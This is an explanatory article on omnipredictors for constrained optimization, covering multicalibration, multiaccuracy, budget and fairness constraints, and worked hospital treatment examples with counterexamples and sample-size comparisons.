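# Omnipredictors for Constrained Optimization: one predictor for many decision-makers with budgets and fairness rules

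## What is an omnipredictor, and why does it fail under constraints?

An omnipredictor is a model that estimates the probability of some event for each person well enough that decision-makers with very different objectives can all compute good decisions from it without retraining. *Omnipredictors for Constrained Optimization* (Hu, Livni Navon, Reingold and Yang, 2023) extends the idea to decisions that must also satisfy constraints, such as a budget or equal treatment rates across groups. Whoever trains the model doesn't need to know the objective or the constraints in advance, only which groups the constraints may refer to.

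Reingold also co-wrote the two papers on which this one mainly builds. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017; published 2018) introduced multicalibration, an accuracy condition from research on fair prediction. *Omnipredictors* (Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues, 2021; published 2022) introduced omnipredictors and showed that multicalibration is enough to produce them.

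### One probability, many decisions

Suppose a hospital has a preventive treatment for a heart condition. A patient x is a record of age, test results and history. The *outcome* y is 1 if the patient develops the condition and 0 otherwise. A *predictor* p gives each patient an estimated probability p(x) that y = 1. The *action* a is the amount of treatment, from 0 (none) to 1 (the full course). A *loss function* ℓ(y, a) measures how bad each combination of outcome and action is, so treating a healthy patient and leaving a sick one untreated can have different losses. A *decision rule* c, such as "treat everyone over 60 with high blood pressure", assigns an action c(x) to every patient.

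In general, no finite set of patient records is enough to find the best of all conceivable rules. The hospital therefore usually fixes a *comparison class* C, such as all decision trees of a certain depth, and looks for decisions whose average loss is at most slightly above that of the best rule in C.

The best rule depends on the loss. Suppose a patient has a 70% chance of developing the condition. Under squared error, (y − a)², the expected loss of action a is 0.7(1 − a)² + 0.3a², which is smallest at a = 0.7. Under absolute error, |y − a|, it is 0.7(1 − a) + 0.3a = 0.7 − 0.4a, which is smallest at a = 1. The patient therefore gets 70% of the course under squared error and the full course under absolute error.

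Standard machine learning deals with this by training a separate model for each loss, and a model trained for one loss often doesn't help in finding the model for another. In an example from *Omnipredictors*, a person has two measurements, x₁ and x₂, and the event has probability x₁/(x₁ + x₂). If missed cases and false alarms are equally bad, the best rule is to treat when x₁ exceeds x₂. If a missed case is four times as bad as a false alarm, the best rule is to treat when the risk is above 20%, that is, when x₁ exceeds a quarter of x₂. The boundaries of these two rules are lines with different slopes, so a hospital that kept only the score x₁ − x₂ could not get the second rule by moving the cutoff.

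With the probability itself in hand, the hospital could handle both losses. Gopalan and colleagues turned this into a definition. A predictor p is an omnipredictor for a family of losses and a comparison class C if, for every loss ℓ in the family, there is a function k that turns a prediction into an action and satisfies

E[ℓ(y, k(p(x)))] ≤ min over c in C of E[ℓ(y, c(x))] + δ,

where E is the average over the population and δ is a small error. The natural k(v) is whatever action would be best if the patient's risk really were v. Finding it takes no further data.

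The true probabilities form an omnipredictor with δ = 0 for every loss and every comparison class. But learning them from samples is impossible in general, so the practical question is which weaker kind of accuracy is enough for omniprediction.

### Calibration, multiaccuracy and multicalibration

*Calibration* is the most familiar candidate. Among patients given the prediction v, a fraction v should develop the condition:

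E[y | p(x) = v] = v for every prediction v.

Calibration is a weak requirement. Suppose half the patients are smokers with a 70% risk and half are non-smokers with a 10% risk. A predictor that gives everyone 40% is perfectly calibrated, but its prediction is 30 points too low for every smoker. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues pointed out that a lender can likewise assign every member of a disadvantaged community the community's average repayment rate and remain calibrated, though this harms the members who would have repaid.

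*Multiaccuracy* asks that the predictor's errors be nearly uncorrelated with every function in a chosen class, here C:

|E[c(x)(y − p(x))]| ≤ α for every c in C.

If C contains the function that is 1 for smokers and 0 for everyone else, the constant prediction of 40% fails, because the left side is 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. *Multicalibration* imposes the condition separately at each prediction value and adds up the errors:

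Σᵥ |E[c(x)(y − p(x)) · 1(p(x) = v)]| ≤ α for every c in C,

where 1(p(x) = v) equals 1 for patients with prediction v and 0 for the rest. A second example separates it from the other two conditions. Suppose 400 patients divide evenly by diabetes and by prediction:

| | Prediction 20% | Prediction 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetic | 40 of 100 fall ill | 40 of 100 fall ill |
| Not diabetic | 0 of 100 fall ill | 80 of 100 fall ill |

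The predictions in each column match the overall illness rate there (40 of 200, then 120 of 200), so the predictor is calibrated. In each row, predictions and illness rates also match on average, at 40%. Yet the prediction in every cell is off by 20 points. For diabetics, the errors in the two columns cancel, which is allowed under multiaccuracy but not under multicalibration.

### From accuracy to good decisions

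The main theorem of *Omnipredictors* covers every loss that is convex and Lipschitz in the action. Convex means that the loss from a weighted average of two actions is at most the same weighted average of their losses. Lipschitz with constant B means that the loss changes by at most B times the change in the action. If the multicalibration error for C is α, acting on the predictions as if they were true gives a loss at most 2αB above that of the best rule in C. With B = 1, an α of 0.01 guarantees a loss within 0.02 of the best rule's. The bound has a small extra term for losses that are Lipschitz only over a limited range of actions.

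The proof compares the predictor with an arbitrary rule c in C, one prediction value v at a time. It assumes that exactly a fraction v of the patients with prediction v fall ill.

1. Replace c's actions by two averages, one over the patients who will fall ill and one over those who won't. No real rule could do this, since it requires knowing the outcome, but by convexity the replacement can only lower c's loss.
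2. Multicalibration means that, among these patients, c(x) is almost uncorrelated with the outcome. The two averages therefore nearly coincide, and by the Lipschitz condition a single common action can replace both at little cost. Over the whole population the cost is at most 2αB.
3. Now c amounts to one constant action for a set of patients of whom a fraction v fall ill. The best constant action for such a set is k(v), which is what the hospital does anyway.

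Once the hospital knows the prediction, the rules in C add almost no useful information. Gopalan and colleagues also showed that multicalibration for C can fail to give an omnipredictor when the losses are not convex.

For some losses, a condition that takes less computation to achieve is enough. Gopalan, Hu and colleagues (2022, published 2023), in *Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability*, proved that calibration and multiaccuracy together suffice for the losses of generalized linear models, which include squared and logistic loss. The proof first replaces the real outcomes with random ones drawn with probability p(x). In this simulated population the predictions are the true probabilities by construction, so acting on them does at least as well as any rule in C. The proof then shows that losses barely change when the real outcomes are restored.

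For a rule c, the change is E[(y − p(x)) · ∂ℓ(c(x))], where ∂ℓ(a) = ℓ(1, a) − ℓ(0, a) is the extra loss if the patient falls ill. Under squared error with a factor of ½, ∂ℓ(a) is ½ − a, so the change is a correlation between the predictor's error and c(x), plus a constant multiple of the average error. Multiaccuracy and calibration keep both small. For the hospital's own decisions, which depend on the patient only through p(x), calibration alone is enough. If C contains only yes-or-no rules, the same two conditions work for any bounded loss, convex or not.

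Calibrated multiaccuracy takes less computation than multicalibration. The algorithms behind these results repeatedly call a subroutine that searches for a rule correlated with the current errors. If each successful search finds a correlation of at least σ, the known bound is on the order of 1/σ² calls for calibrated multiaccuracy and 1/(α²σ⁴) for multicalibration.

*Agnostic Learning, Multicalibration, and Omniprediction* (Kanade, 2026) gives an example in which a predictor that is multiaccurate but not calibrated does worse than a simple rule. In a medical version of the example, patients have three yes-or-no test results, with all combinations equally common, and fall ill exactly when at least two are positive. A predictor applies this formula with the third result reversed. Its errors are uncorrelated with every function of the first two results, so it is perfectly multiaccurate for that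 class. But it is wrong about half of all patients, while treating whenever the first two results are both positive is wrong for only a quarter.

None of these conditions is necessary, however. In *Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction*, Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues (2026) constructed omnipredictors for all convex, Lipschitz losses. These omnipredictors' average prediction misses the true average rate by at least 25 percentage points. Moving any prediction toward the true probability preserves the guarantee, so one can start from an inaccurate omnipredictor and correct only the predictions that are too high, or only those that are too low. The remaining errors are then all in the same direction. The construction needs a comparison class too weak to detect the pattern in the outcomes. Multicalibration is a reliable way to get an omnipredictor, but an omnipredictor need not be accurate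 even on average.

### Why a budget changes the problem

Everything so far relies on locality, meaning that a patient's best action depends only on the loss function and that patient's own prediction. The hospital can therefore decide about each patient without knowing who else is on the ward.

Hu and colleagues stress that an omnipredictor's guarantee fails under a budget even when every prediction equals the true probability. Suppose two clinics have perfect predictions and the same loss, which counts only untreated illness. Each can afford full treatment for 20% of its patients.

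| Risk | Share of patients, clinic A | Share of patients, clinic B |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 30% |
| 50% | 30% | 30% |
| 10% | 60% | 40% |

Clinic A should treat all its 90% patients and spend the other half of its budget on a third of its 50% patients. Clinic B can't afford to treat all its 90% patients, so it should treat none of its 50% patients. The loss, the budget and the prediction for a 50% patient are the same at both clinics, so no function of those three alone can be right for both. If clinic B used clinic A's rule, it would treat 40% of its patients, twice as many as it can afford, and if clinic A used clinic B's, it would leave two thirds of its budget unspent.

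Adding a penalty per treatment to the loss could restore locality, but the right penalty depends on the whole population. It must equal the loss from a 50% risk of untreated illness at clinic A and a 90% risk at clinic B. More accurate predictions would not help, since these are already perfect. The step from predictions to actions has to change, so Hu and colleagues have the decision-maker solve the constrained problem for the simulated population as a whole.

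### Fairness constraints and the earlier approach

Other common constraints concern groups. Divide the patients into groups that do not overlap, such as men and women, or age bands. Alongside the budget, Hu and colleagues consider three standard fairness constraints:

| Constraint | Requirement on the rule c |
|---|---|
| Budget | The average of c(x) over all patients is at most B |
| Statistical parity | The average of c(x) is nearly equal in every group |
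| Equal opportunity | Among patients with y = 1, the average of c(x) is nearly equal in every group |
| Equalized odds | The same holds among patients with y = 1 and, separately, among those with y = 0 |

Fairness rules break locality in the same way as a budget. Whether giving one woman more treatment keeps treatment balanced between men and women depends on what all the other patients receive.

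Hardt, Price and Srebro introduced equal opportunity and equalized odds in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) as alternatives to statistical parity. They objected that a lender can satisfy parity by accepting qualified applicants from one group and unqualified ones from another, as long as the acceptance rates match. Parity can also rule out a perfectly accurate predictor when the groups differ in how often the outcome occurs.

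They also showed how to enforce the new constraints on an existing risk score without retraining. For equal opportunity, the method sets one cutoff per group so that the same share of actual positives clears it in every group. Equalized odds requires equal true positive and false positive rates across groups, so some groups may need a cutoff chosen at random from two. The resulting rule has the lowest expected loss of any that satisfies the constraint and uses only the score, the group and randomness.

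If the score is the true probability, the adjusted rule is the best of all rules that satisfy the constraint, and Hardt and colleagues bound the extra loss when the score is close to the truth. But we may not know how close a learned score is. For example, the earlier predictor gave smokers and non-smokers the same 40% risk. If men and women have the same share of smokers and the same risks, the best rule that the method can derive from this score under absolute error is to treat nobody, with an average loss of 0.4. Treating only the smokers would also satisfy equal opportunity between men and women, with an average loss of 0.2.

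Hu and colleagues require decisions based on the predictor to perform nearly as well as the best rule in C that satisfies the constraints, even if that rule uses information about the patient that the predictor leaves out. If "treat the smokers" is in C, a predictor that does not distinguish smokers from non-smokers does not qualify. Their framework allows graded actions as well as yes-or-no decisions, and it allows constraints unrelated to fairness.

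## How do different decision-makers get constrained decisions from one predictor?

A decision-maker with constraints treats the predictions as true, works out the best rule for the whole population on that assumption, and applies the rule to real people. Hu and colleagues call a predictor a constrained omnipredictor if this procedure works, up to a small error, for every task in a large family.

### The task and the guarantee

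A task has one average to minimise and limits on some others. The decision-maker looks for a rule c that

minimises E[f₀(x, c(x), y)]

subject to E[fⱼ(x, c(x), y)] ≤ 0 for every constraint j.

Here f₀ is the loss and each fⱼ is a constraint. In the paper's main results, these functions may depend only on the patient's group, the action and the outcome. A hospital could therefore count untreated illness as twice as bad in children as in adults, if children are one of the groups.

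A budget of B becomes f(x, a, y) = a − B. For statistical parity, let g(x) be the patient's group and rᵢ the share of the population in group i. The constraint requires 1(g(x) = i)·a − rᵢ·a to average zero for each group i, so that each group gets treatment in proportion to its size. An equation like this is two inequalities, one for f and one for −f. Equal opportunity has the same form, with a·y in place of a and the group's share of all future cases in place of rᵢ.

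The *simulated distribution* is the population from the unconstrained proof, where each real patient x has outcome 1 with probability p(x). The decision-maker solves the constrained task on this distribution.

Definition 2.1, in the revised version of the paper, states what must follow. Besides the comparison class C, it uses a second class C′, which contains the rules the decision-maker searches through. Let

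- β be the lowest real loss of any rule in C that meets every constraint exactly in the real population, and
- β′ be the lowest simulated loss of any rule in C′ that misses no constraint by more than ε/3 in the simulated one.

The predictor is an omnipredictor with error ε if the following holds for every task in the family. Any rule in C′ whose simulated loss is at most β′ + ε/3, and which misses no constraint by more than 2ε/3 in simulation, has a real loss of at most β + ε and misses no real constraint by more than ε. Write sol(D, T, b, e) for the rules that, under distribution D, have a loss of at most b on task T and miss no constraint by more than e. With D for the real distribution and Dₚ for the simulated one, the condition is

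C′ ∩ sol(Dₚ, T, β′ + ε/3, 2ε/3) ⊆ sol(D, T, β + ε, ε).

This covers every near-optimal rule, so the decision-maker can use an approximate solver, and it doesn't matter which of several good answers the solver returns.

The benchmark rule from C must meet the constraints exactly, while the decision-maker's rule may violate each by up to ε. A hospital that can't exceed its budget B can enter B − ε instead. Its spending then stays within B, but the benchmark becomes the best rule in C that spends at most B − ε.

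The error can be large for small groups. The parity constraint is an average over the whole population, so if decisions miss it by ε, the treatment rate in a group with population share r can differ from the overall rate by ε/r. If ε = 0.01 and the group makes up 5% of patients, the difference can be 20 percentage points.

If no rule in C meets the constraints, β is infinite, so the definition gives no bound on the loss. This happens, for example, when a hospital can treat at most 30% of patients but every rule in C treats at least half.

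### Why the simulated answer carries over

Lemma 3.1 reduces the definition to two conditions, one for entering the simulation and one for leaving it. Both conditions apply to the loss and every constraint.

- Entry: for every rule c in C there is a rule c′ in C′ whose simulated averages are each at most ε/3 above the corresponding real averages of c.
- Exit: for every rule in C′, each real average is at most ε/3 above the simulated one.

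The entry condition requires the same c′ to work for the loss and every constraint. It is not met if one counterpart has a low loss and a different one stays within budget.

Given both conditions, the proof takes four steps.

1. Take the best rule c in C that meets the real constraints. Its real loss is β. (If no rule reaches β exactly, take one arbitrarily close.)
2. By the entry condition, c has a counterpart c′ in C′ with a simulated loss of at most β + ε/3, and c′ misses no simulated constraint by more than ε/3. It is therefore one of the rules over which β′ is the minimum, so β′ ≤ β + ε/3.
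3. The decision-maker finds a rule in C′ whose simulated loss is within ε/3 of β′, and so at most β + 2ε/3. It misses no simulated constraint by more than 2ε/3.
4. By the exit condition, moving this rule to the real population adds at most ε/3 to its loss and to each constraint average. The totals are β + ε and ε.

Suppose ε = 0.03, the budget is 30%, and the best rule in C that respects it has a loss of 0.32. The limits then grow as follows:

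| Rule and population | Loss at most | Average treatment at most |
|---|---|---|
| Best rule in C, real | 0.32 | 30% |
| Its counterpart in C′, simulated | 0.33 | 31% |
| The decision-maker's rule, simulated | 0.34 | 32% |
| The decision-maker's rule, real | 0.35 | 33% |

The second row is why the decision-maker has to relax the simulated constraints slightly. Without that slack, the counterpart of the best rule might violate the constraints, and the simulated task might have no solution.

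The exit condition does not involve C. So if the simulated task has a solution, the decision-maker's real violations stay within ε even when no rule in C is feasible, though there is then no feasible rule in C to compare its loss with.

Both conditions compare a real average with a simulated one, and Claim C.1 gives the exact difference. For any rule c and any loss or constraint f,

real E[f(x, c(x), y)] − simulated E[f(x, c(x), y)] = E[(y − p(x)) · ∂f(x, c(x))],

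where the average on the right is over the real population and ∂f(x, a) = f(x, a, 1) − f(x, a, 0). This extends the earlier formula for losses to constraints.

The proof uses the fact that y is either 0 or 1, so f(x, a, y) = f(x, a, 0) + y · ∂f(x, a). The first term has the same average in both populations because the patients and their actions are the same. The averages of the second term differ by the average of (y − p(x)) · ∂f(x, a), because the simulated outcome of patient x averages p(x).

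Budgets and statistical parity don't depend on outcomes, so ∂f is zero for both, and a rule's spending and treatment rates are the same in the two populations. Even a predictor that is wrong about every patient can't make the hospital exceed its budget, though it can lead the hospital to treat the wrong people. The first version of the paper therefore gives zero constraint error, apart from sampling error, for limits on a group's average action.

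Equal opportunity does depend on outcomes. If group i accounts for a share sᵢ of all future cases, ∂f is (1(g(x) = i) − sᵢ)·a, so prediction errors among treated patients can lead to decisions that violate the constraint. The accuracy conditions on the predictor are meant to keep the average product of ∂f and the prediction error small.

*Fairness in Limited Resources Settings* (2026) applies the same idea to the allocation of scarce resources. If a predictor has a small calibration error, a requirement such as equal opportunity that is enforced on the simulated distribution also holds on the real one, up to an error. According to the paper, this has the same practical advantage of needing no new labelled samples for the adjustment.

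### Computing the rule

In the simulated population, a patient's outcome depends on the patient only through the prediction, and the loss and constraints depend on the patient only through the group. Two patients with the same group and prediction are therefore interchangeable. For any rule c, Hu and colleagues construct the counterpart c′ in the entry condition by averaging c's actions over patients with the same group and prediction. If the loss and constraints are convex, this averaging cannot increase the simulated average of the loss or of any constraint.

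The class C′ can thus consist of just the rules c(x) = τ(g(x), p(x)), where τ is a table with one action for each pair of group and prediction. If the loss or the constraints are not convex, averaging actions could increase the loss or violate a constraint, so the table instead assigns each pair a lottery over actions. The lottery uses each action as often as c does for that pair, so every simulated average stays the same.

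Write prob(i, v) for the share of the population that is in group i and has prediction v. The conference version of Hu and colleagues' paper writes out the resulting program in full. Choose the entries τ(i, v) to minimise

Σᵢ Σᵥ prob(i, v) · [v · f₀(i, τ(i, v), 1) + (1 − v) · f₀(i, τ(i, v), 0)],

while keeping the same sum, with fⱼ in place of f₀, at or below ε/3 for every constraint j. The bracket is the expected loss of a patient whose risk really is v. With a convex loss and convex constraints, this is a convex program, which standard software solves efficiently.

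In the lottery version, the decision-maker solves for the probability of each action in each cell. The loss and the constraints are linear in these probabilities whatever the shape of f₀ and fⱼ, so this is a linear program. The list of possible actions must be finite.

The convex program's size is on the order of the number of groups times the number of prediction values times the number of constraints. The linear program is larger by a factor of the number of actions. With 10 groups and predictions in whole percentages from 0 to 100, the table has 1,010 entries. If each entry holds a probability for each of 11 possible doses, the table has 11,110 probabilities. Neither number grows with the number of patients or the complexity of C. If the predictor has too many distinct values, rounding them to multiples of ε′/2 adds at most ε′/2 to its accuracy error.

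The only unknown facts about the population in this program are the shares prob(i, v). Estimating them takes patient records but no outcomes, because the prediction v stands in for the illness rate in each cell. To bring the total error in the shares below ε₁/3 with probability at least 1 − δ, a sample on the order of

(t·|V| + log(1/δ)) / ε₁²

records is enough, where t is the number of groups and |V| the number of prediction values. For the 1,010 cells above and ε₁ = 0.05, that is roughly 400,000 records, up to a constant factor. This is a lot for one clinic, but the shares do not depend on anyone's loss or constraints. The model's builder can estimate them once, during training, and supply them with the predictor. Decision-makers then need no data of their own.

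### One predictor, several decision-makers

Suppose a predictor gives only three values, 80%, 50% and 20%, and the population divides equally between groups A and B. Three hospitals use it. Each assigns a loss of 1 to every untreated patient who falls ill and 0.4 to every treatment, so f₀ = y(1 − a) + 0.4a. For a patient with prediction v, the expected loss is v − (v − 0.4)a. Full treatment therefore lowers the expected loss by 0.4 at a prediction of 80% and by 0.1 at 50%, but raises it by 0.2 at 20%. Treating nobody gives an average loss of 0.41.

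The first hospital has no constraint, the second has a budget of 30%, and the third has the same budget and must also satisfy parity. Ignoring the small tolerances, solving the program with six unknowns gives these rules:

| | A, 80% | A, 50% | A, 20% | B, 80% | B, 50% | B, 20% | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of population | 18% | 20% | 12% | 2% | 10% | 38% | |
| Treated, no constraint | all | all | none | all | all | none | 0.30 |
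| Treated, budget | all | 1/3 | none | all | 1/3 | none | 0.32 |
| Treated, budget and parity | 5/6 | none | none | all | all | 3/38 | 0.338 |

With no constraint, the hospital treats everyone for whom treatment lowers the expected loss, which is half the population. With the budget, it treats the 20% of the population with the highest prediction and has enough left for a third of the patients with a prediction of 50%. It can choose them by lottery or, if doses are divisible, give each patient in that group a third of a course. Both options have the same expected loss because the loss is linear in the dose.

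Under parity, each group treats 30% of its members. Group A has more patients at 80% than it can treat, so a sixth of them go untreated. Group B treats everyone at 80% and 50% and still has to treat about 8% of its patients at 20%. Each of these last treatments raises the loss by 0.2, but the best rule includes them because each one allows group A to treat one more patient at 80%, which lowers the loss by 0.4. Without the budget, both groups would treat 36% of their members, which is enough for group A to treat all its patients at 80%.

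The same program can handle a constraint that depends on outcomes no one has observed yet. For every 100 people in the whole population, the predictions imply 26.8 cases in group A and 14.2 in group B. The budget rule treats 66% of group A's future cases and 23% of group B's. A hospital that wanted equal opportunity within the budget would treat about 46% of future cases in each group, for a loss of 0.330. It would leave part of its budget unused, because reaching more of group B's cases would mean treating patients with a predicted risk of 20%, which takes five treatments for every case reached.

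Changing the loss takes no retraining either. Under squared error with the 30% budget, the best rule gives patients 69%, 39% and 9% of a course. It subtracts 11 points from each prediction, which lowers the average treatment from 41% to 30%. Hu and colleagues describe a two-patient case geometrically, where the best pair of actions is the point within the budget that is closest to the pair of predictions.

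These losses are all simulated, and Claim C.1 shows how far the real losses can differ from them. For the three hospitals' loss, ∂f₀ = 1 − a, so only errors about untreated patients matter. Suppose group A's patients with a predicted risk of 50% actually have a 60% risk. The budget rule leaves two thirds of them untreated, so its real loss is higher than its simulated loss by 0.20 × 2/3 × 0.10, or about 0.013, while its spending is still exactly 30%.

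### What each side must know

Each decision-maker needs the predictor, every patient's group, and its own loss and constraints. It also needs the population shares, either from the builder or from its own sample of patients, which doesn't have to include outcomes. It needs the group labels even when the predictor already uses group membership, because patients with the same prediction can get different treatment in different groups, as patients with a prediction of 50% do under parity. If a hospital's budget changes next year, it can solve the program again with the new budget.

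The builder needs data with outcomes, the comparison class C and the list of groups. They must also know what kinds of loss and constraint to expect, such as whether these are convex, because this determines how accurate the predictor has to be. But the builder does not need to know any particular loss or constraint, or how many decision-makers there will be.

This separation is harder to achieve when predictions and decisions alternate over time. *Online Omniprediction with Long-Term Constraints* (Bechavod, Lu and Roth, 2025) considers a forecaster who publishes a prediction in each round, while an adversary may choose the outcomes. Each decision-maker drops any action that has broken one of its constraints, then picks the best remaining action as if the forecast were correct. Because each action is dropped after its first violation, the total violation never exceeds the number of actions,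 however many rounds there are. The benchmark includes only actions that satisfy the constraints in every round. However, the forecaster's algorithm takes every decision-maker's utility and constraint functions as input, and its running time grows in proportion to their number. Hu and colleagues avoid this, but their guarantee assumes that the population stays the same.

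## How accurate must the predictor be within each group?

A constraint can apply to just one group of patients, so the predictor's errors must be small within every group, not just across the whole population. Hu and colleagues prove three theorems about what kind of accuracy is enough, and which theorem applies depends on the shape of the losses and constraints.

All three require *group calibration*: within each group, a fraction v of the patients with prediction v fall ill. The error is a single sum over groups i and prediction values v:

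Σᵢ Σᵥ |E[(y − v) · 1(g(x) = i, p(x) = v)]|.

Group calibration is enough for the step from simulated outcomes back to real ones. The decision-maker's action depends only on a patient's group and prediction, so the same is true of ∂f, the extra loss or constraint value if the patient falls ill. The real and simulated averages therefore differ by at most the calibration error times the largest size of ∂f. The step from real outcomes to simulated ones is harder because a rule in C can use anything in the patient's record, and the theorems differ on this step.

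### Three theorems

| | Losses and constraints | Needed besides group calibration | Largest error for each condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem 4.4 | Convex, with ∂f a straight line in the action | Group multiaccuracy | ε/6 |
| Theorem 4.6 | Convex and Lipschitz | Group multicalibration | ε/15 |
| Theorem 4.7 | Any shape, with finitely many actions | Group level-set multiaccuracy | ε/3 |

Theorem 4.4 covers absolute and squared loss, each multiplied by ½ to fit the theorem's scale, and also budgets, statistical parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds. In all these cases ∂f(x, a) = τ₁ + τ₂a, where τ₁ and τ₂ are numbers between −1 and 1 that depend only on the group. When a rule c enters the simulation, its average therefore changes by two terms. Group calibration keeps the τ₁ term below ε/6. The τ₂ term is a correlation between c(x) and the predictor's errors, and *group multiaccuracy*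 keeps it below ε/6 by requiring

Σᵢ |E[(y − p(x)) · c(x) · 1(g(x) = i)]| ≤ ε/6 for every c in C.

Together they use up the ε/3 that the entry condition allows.

Theorem 4.6 covers losses such as a scaled version of |a − y|³, whose ∂f is curved. Errors can be uncorrelated with c(x) and still be correlated with a curved function of it. The proof therefore applies the averaging argument from *Omnipredictors* inside each combination of group and prediction. *Group multicalibration*, which is multicalibration with a separate term for each group, makes this possible. The averaging step adds an error of at most 4ε/15 and the switch to simulated outcomes adds another ε/15, which again totals ε/3.

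Theorem 4.7 allows constraints on how often each action occurs, such as "exactly a third of patients get each of three doses". Here ∂f can be any bounded function of group and action. The predictor must therefore be right on average among the people in each group to whom c gives each action:

Σᵢ Σₐ |E[(y − p(x)) · 1(g(x) = i, c(x) = a)]| ≤ ε/3 for every c in C.

This is *group level-set multiaccuracy*. It doesn't constrain each prediction value separately, so it isn't simply a stronger form of multicalibration. If C contains only yes-or-no rules, the conditions of Theorem 4.4 imply it up to a constant factor, because each rule c marks the treated patients and 1 − c marks the rest.

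### Why overall accuracy is not enough

Hu and colleagues' first counterexample (Claim H.1) has four equally common types of patient in two groups. The average treatment must be exactly 0.375 in group A and 0.125 in group B, and the loss is |a − y|. C contains a single rule c, and the predictor predicts a 50% risk for everyone.

| | Group | True risk | Rule c | Best rule from the predictor | Best rule from the true risks |
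|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | A | 50% | 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.75 |
| Type 2 | B | 50% | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0 |
| Type 3 | A | 0% | 0 | 0.375 | 0 |
| Type 4 | B | 100% | 0 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| Average loss | | | 0.5 | 0.5625 | 0.4375 |

The predictor is calibrated, since half of all patients fall ill. It is also perfectly multicalibrated for C, because c treats only types 1 and 2, for which the predictions are correct.

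Types 1 and 2 have an expected loss of 0.5 whether or not they are treated, so only the treatment of types 3 and 4 affects the total loss. The rule c puts all of group A's treatment on type 1 and leaves type 3 untreated. A decision-maker with the constant prediction can't tell types 1 and 3 apart and must treat both at a rate of 0.375. In group B, spreading the treatment lowers type 4's loss a little, but not enough to offset the added loss from treating type 3. Allowing small violations of the constraints doesn't close the gap either, so the predictor is not a constrained omnipredictor when ε is small.

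The paper presents this example under the heading "Group Multiaccuracy is Necessary", but the predictor fails group calibration. It predicts 50% for both groups, while the true average risk is 25% in group A and 75% in group B. It satisfies group multiaccuracy for c exactly.

A variation not in the paper shows that group multiaccuracy can't be dropped either. Suppose half of each group will fall ill, the predictor again assigns everyone a 50% risk, and c treats exactly the patients who will fall ill in group A and those who will stay healthy in group B. The predictor is calibrated in both groups, and its errors are uncorrelated with c overall because the correlations in the two groups cancel. But if the loss counts only mistakes in group A, c has a loss of zero, while the best rule based on the predictor has a loss of 0.25.

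Claim H.2 does the same for Theorem 4.7. Three equally common types have true risks of 25%, 100% and 25%, and c gives them doses of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Each dose must go to a third of the patients, and the loss is |a − y|³. A constant prediction of 50% satisfies group multicalibration, but the decision-maker must then assign the three doses by lottery. The lottery's loss is 0.270, compared with 0.267 for c.

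### Small groups and overlapping groups

All these errors are averages over the whole population, so they can be small even when the errors in a small group are large. With ε = 0.01 and a parity constraint, the treatment rate in a group that makes up 2% of the population can be off by ε/0.02, or 50 percentage points.

A hospital can avoid this for parity, because neither simulating the outcomes nor averaging c's actions among people with the same group and prediction changes a group's treatment rate. The paper doesn't spell it out, but this implies that the hospital can demand exact parity in its program and keep the same guarantee on its loss. The error in the estimated population shares remains.

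Equal opportunity has no such remedy, because it depends on the predictions being right. If a share π of the population falls ill and a group accounts for a share s of the cases, the group's treatment rate among future cases can be off by ε/(sπ). With π = 10% and ε = 0.01, even a group with 20% of all cases can be off by 50 percentage points. Keeping that group's error within 5 points would require ε = 0.001.

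The groups can't overlap, so a builder who wants to protect people by sex, race and age at once must define a separate group for every combination before training. Ten yes-or-no attributes give 1,024 groups, each containing less than 0.1% of people on average.

Globus-Harris, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Multicalibrated Regression for Downstream Fairness*, independently found a way around this for a narrower problem. Their decisions are yes or no, the loss is the share of wrong decisions, and the constraints concern fairness. They work mainly with false positive rates, the share of healthy people who get treated. Without constraints, the best rule treats everyone with a risk above ½. With constraints, each group g gets one number λ, and the best rule treats a patient when the risk exceeds

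(1 + Λ)/(2 + Λ), where Λ = Σ λ · (g(x) − β).

Here g(x) is 1 for members of the group and 0 for others, and β is the group's share of all healthy people. The formula holds when 2 + Λ is positive; when it is negative, the inequality flips. In effect, the loss from a false positive is 1 + Λ instead of 1. If Λ = 1 for some patient, the cutoff rises from ½ to ⅔. With k overlapping groups, the decision-maker has to find k numbers rather than a separate cutoff for each of up to 2ᵏ combinations of groups.

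The predictor must be multicalibrated for the comparison rules, the groups, their products, and a family of cutoff rules. If the multicalibration error is α, the share of wrong decisions is at most 5α + 4√α above that of the best fair rule in the class. Because of the square root, guaranteeing an excess of at most one percentage point requires an α of about 0.000006. Hu and colleagues' bounds have no square root and cover many more losses, but Globus-Harris and colleagues point out that splitting overlapping groups into combinations makes the data and computation needed grow exponentially with the number of groups. Globus-Harris and colleagues' own fairness constraints are also weighted by group size, so they have the same problem with small groups.

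They tested the method on Pennsylvania census data, with overlapping groups defined by gender and race. The base model used standard gradient-boosted decision trees. After 2,000 rounds of adjustment with a fairness tolerance of 0.01, the largest fairness violation was 0.0098 and the classification error was 0.1987. Tightening the tolerance to 0.003 raised the error only modestly. These results are encouraging for the adjustment step, but they don't test whether multicalibration improves the decisions, because the base model wasn't guaranteed to be multicalibrated.

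Xian and Zhao (2024), in *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification*, also allow overlapping groups, and their method works even when the decision-maker can't observe who belongs to which group. It predicts group membership and adds a group-based penalty to the estimated risk of each decision. The bound on unfairness depends on the membership predictor's multicalibration error, but the bound on lost accuracy depends on how far the estimated risks are from the true ones. Guaranteeing a small loss therefore requires accurate risk estimates, a much stronger demand than competing with a fixed class C. In tests on several datasets, their method had an advantage over existing ones when the fairness requirement was strict.

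### What the accuracy costs in data

Several papers from 2026 determine how many labelled examples it takes to meet these conditions. The table leaves out constants, logarithmic factors and the size of the comparison class, so readers can use it to compare the requirements but not to estimate how much data a hospital would need.

| Goal | Samples grow like | At ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained omniprediction | 1/ε² | 10,000 |
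| Calibration plus multiaccuracy, randomized predictor | 1/ε^(5/2) | 100,000 |
| Calibration plus multiaccuracy, fixed predictor | 1/ε^(8/3) | 215,000 |
| Multicalibration | 1/ε³ | 1,000,000 |

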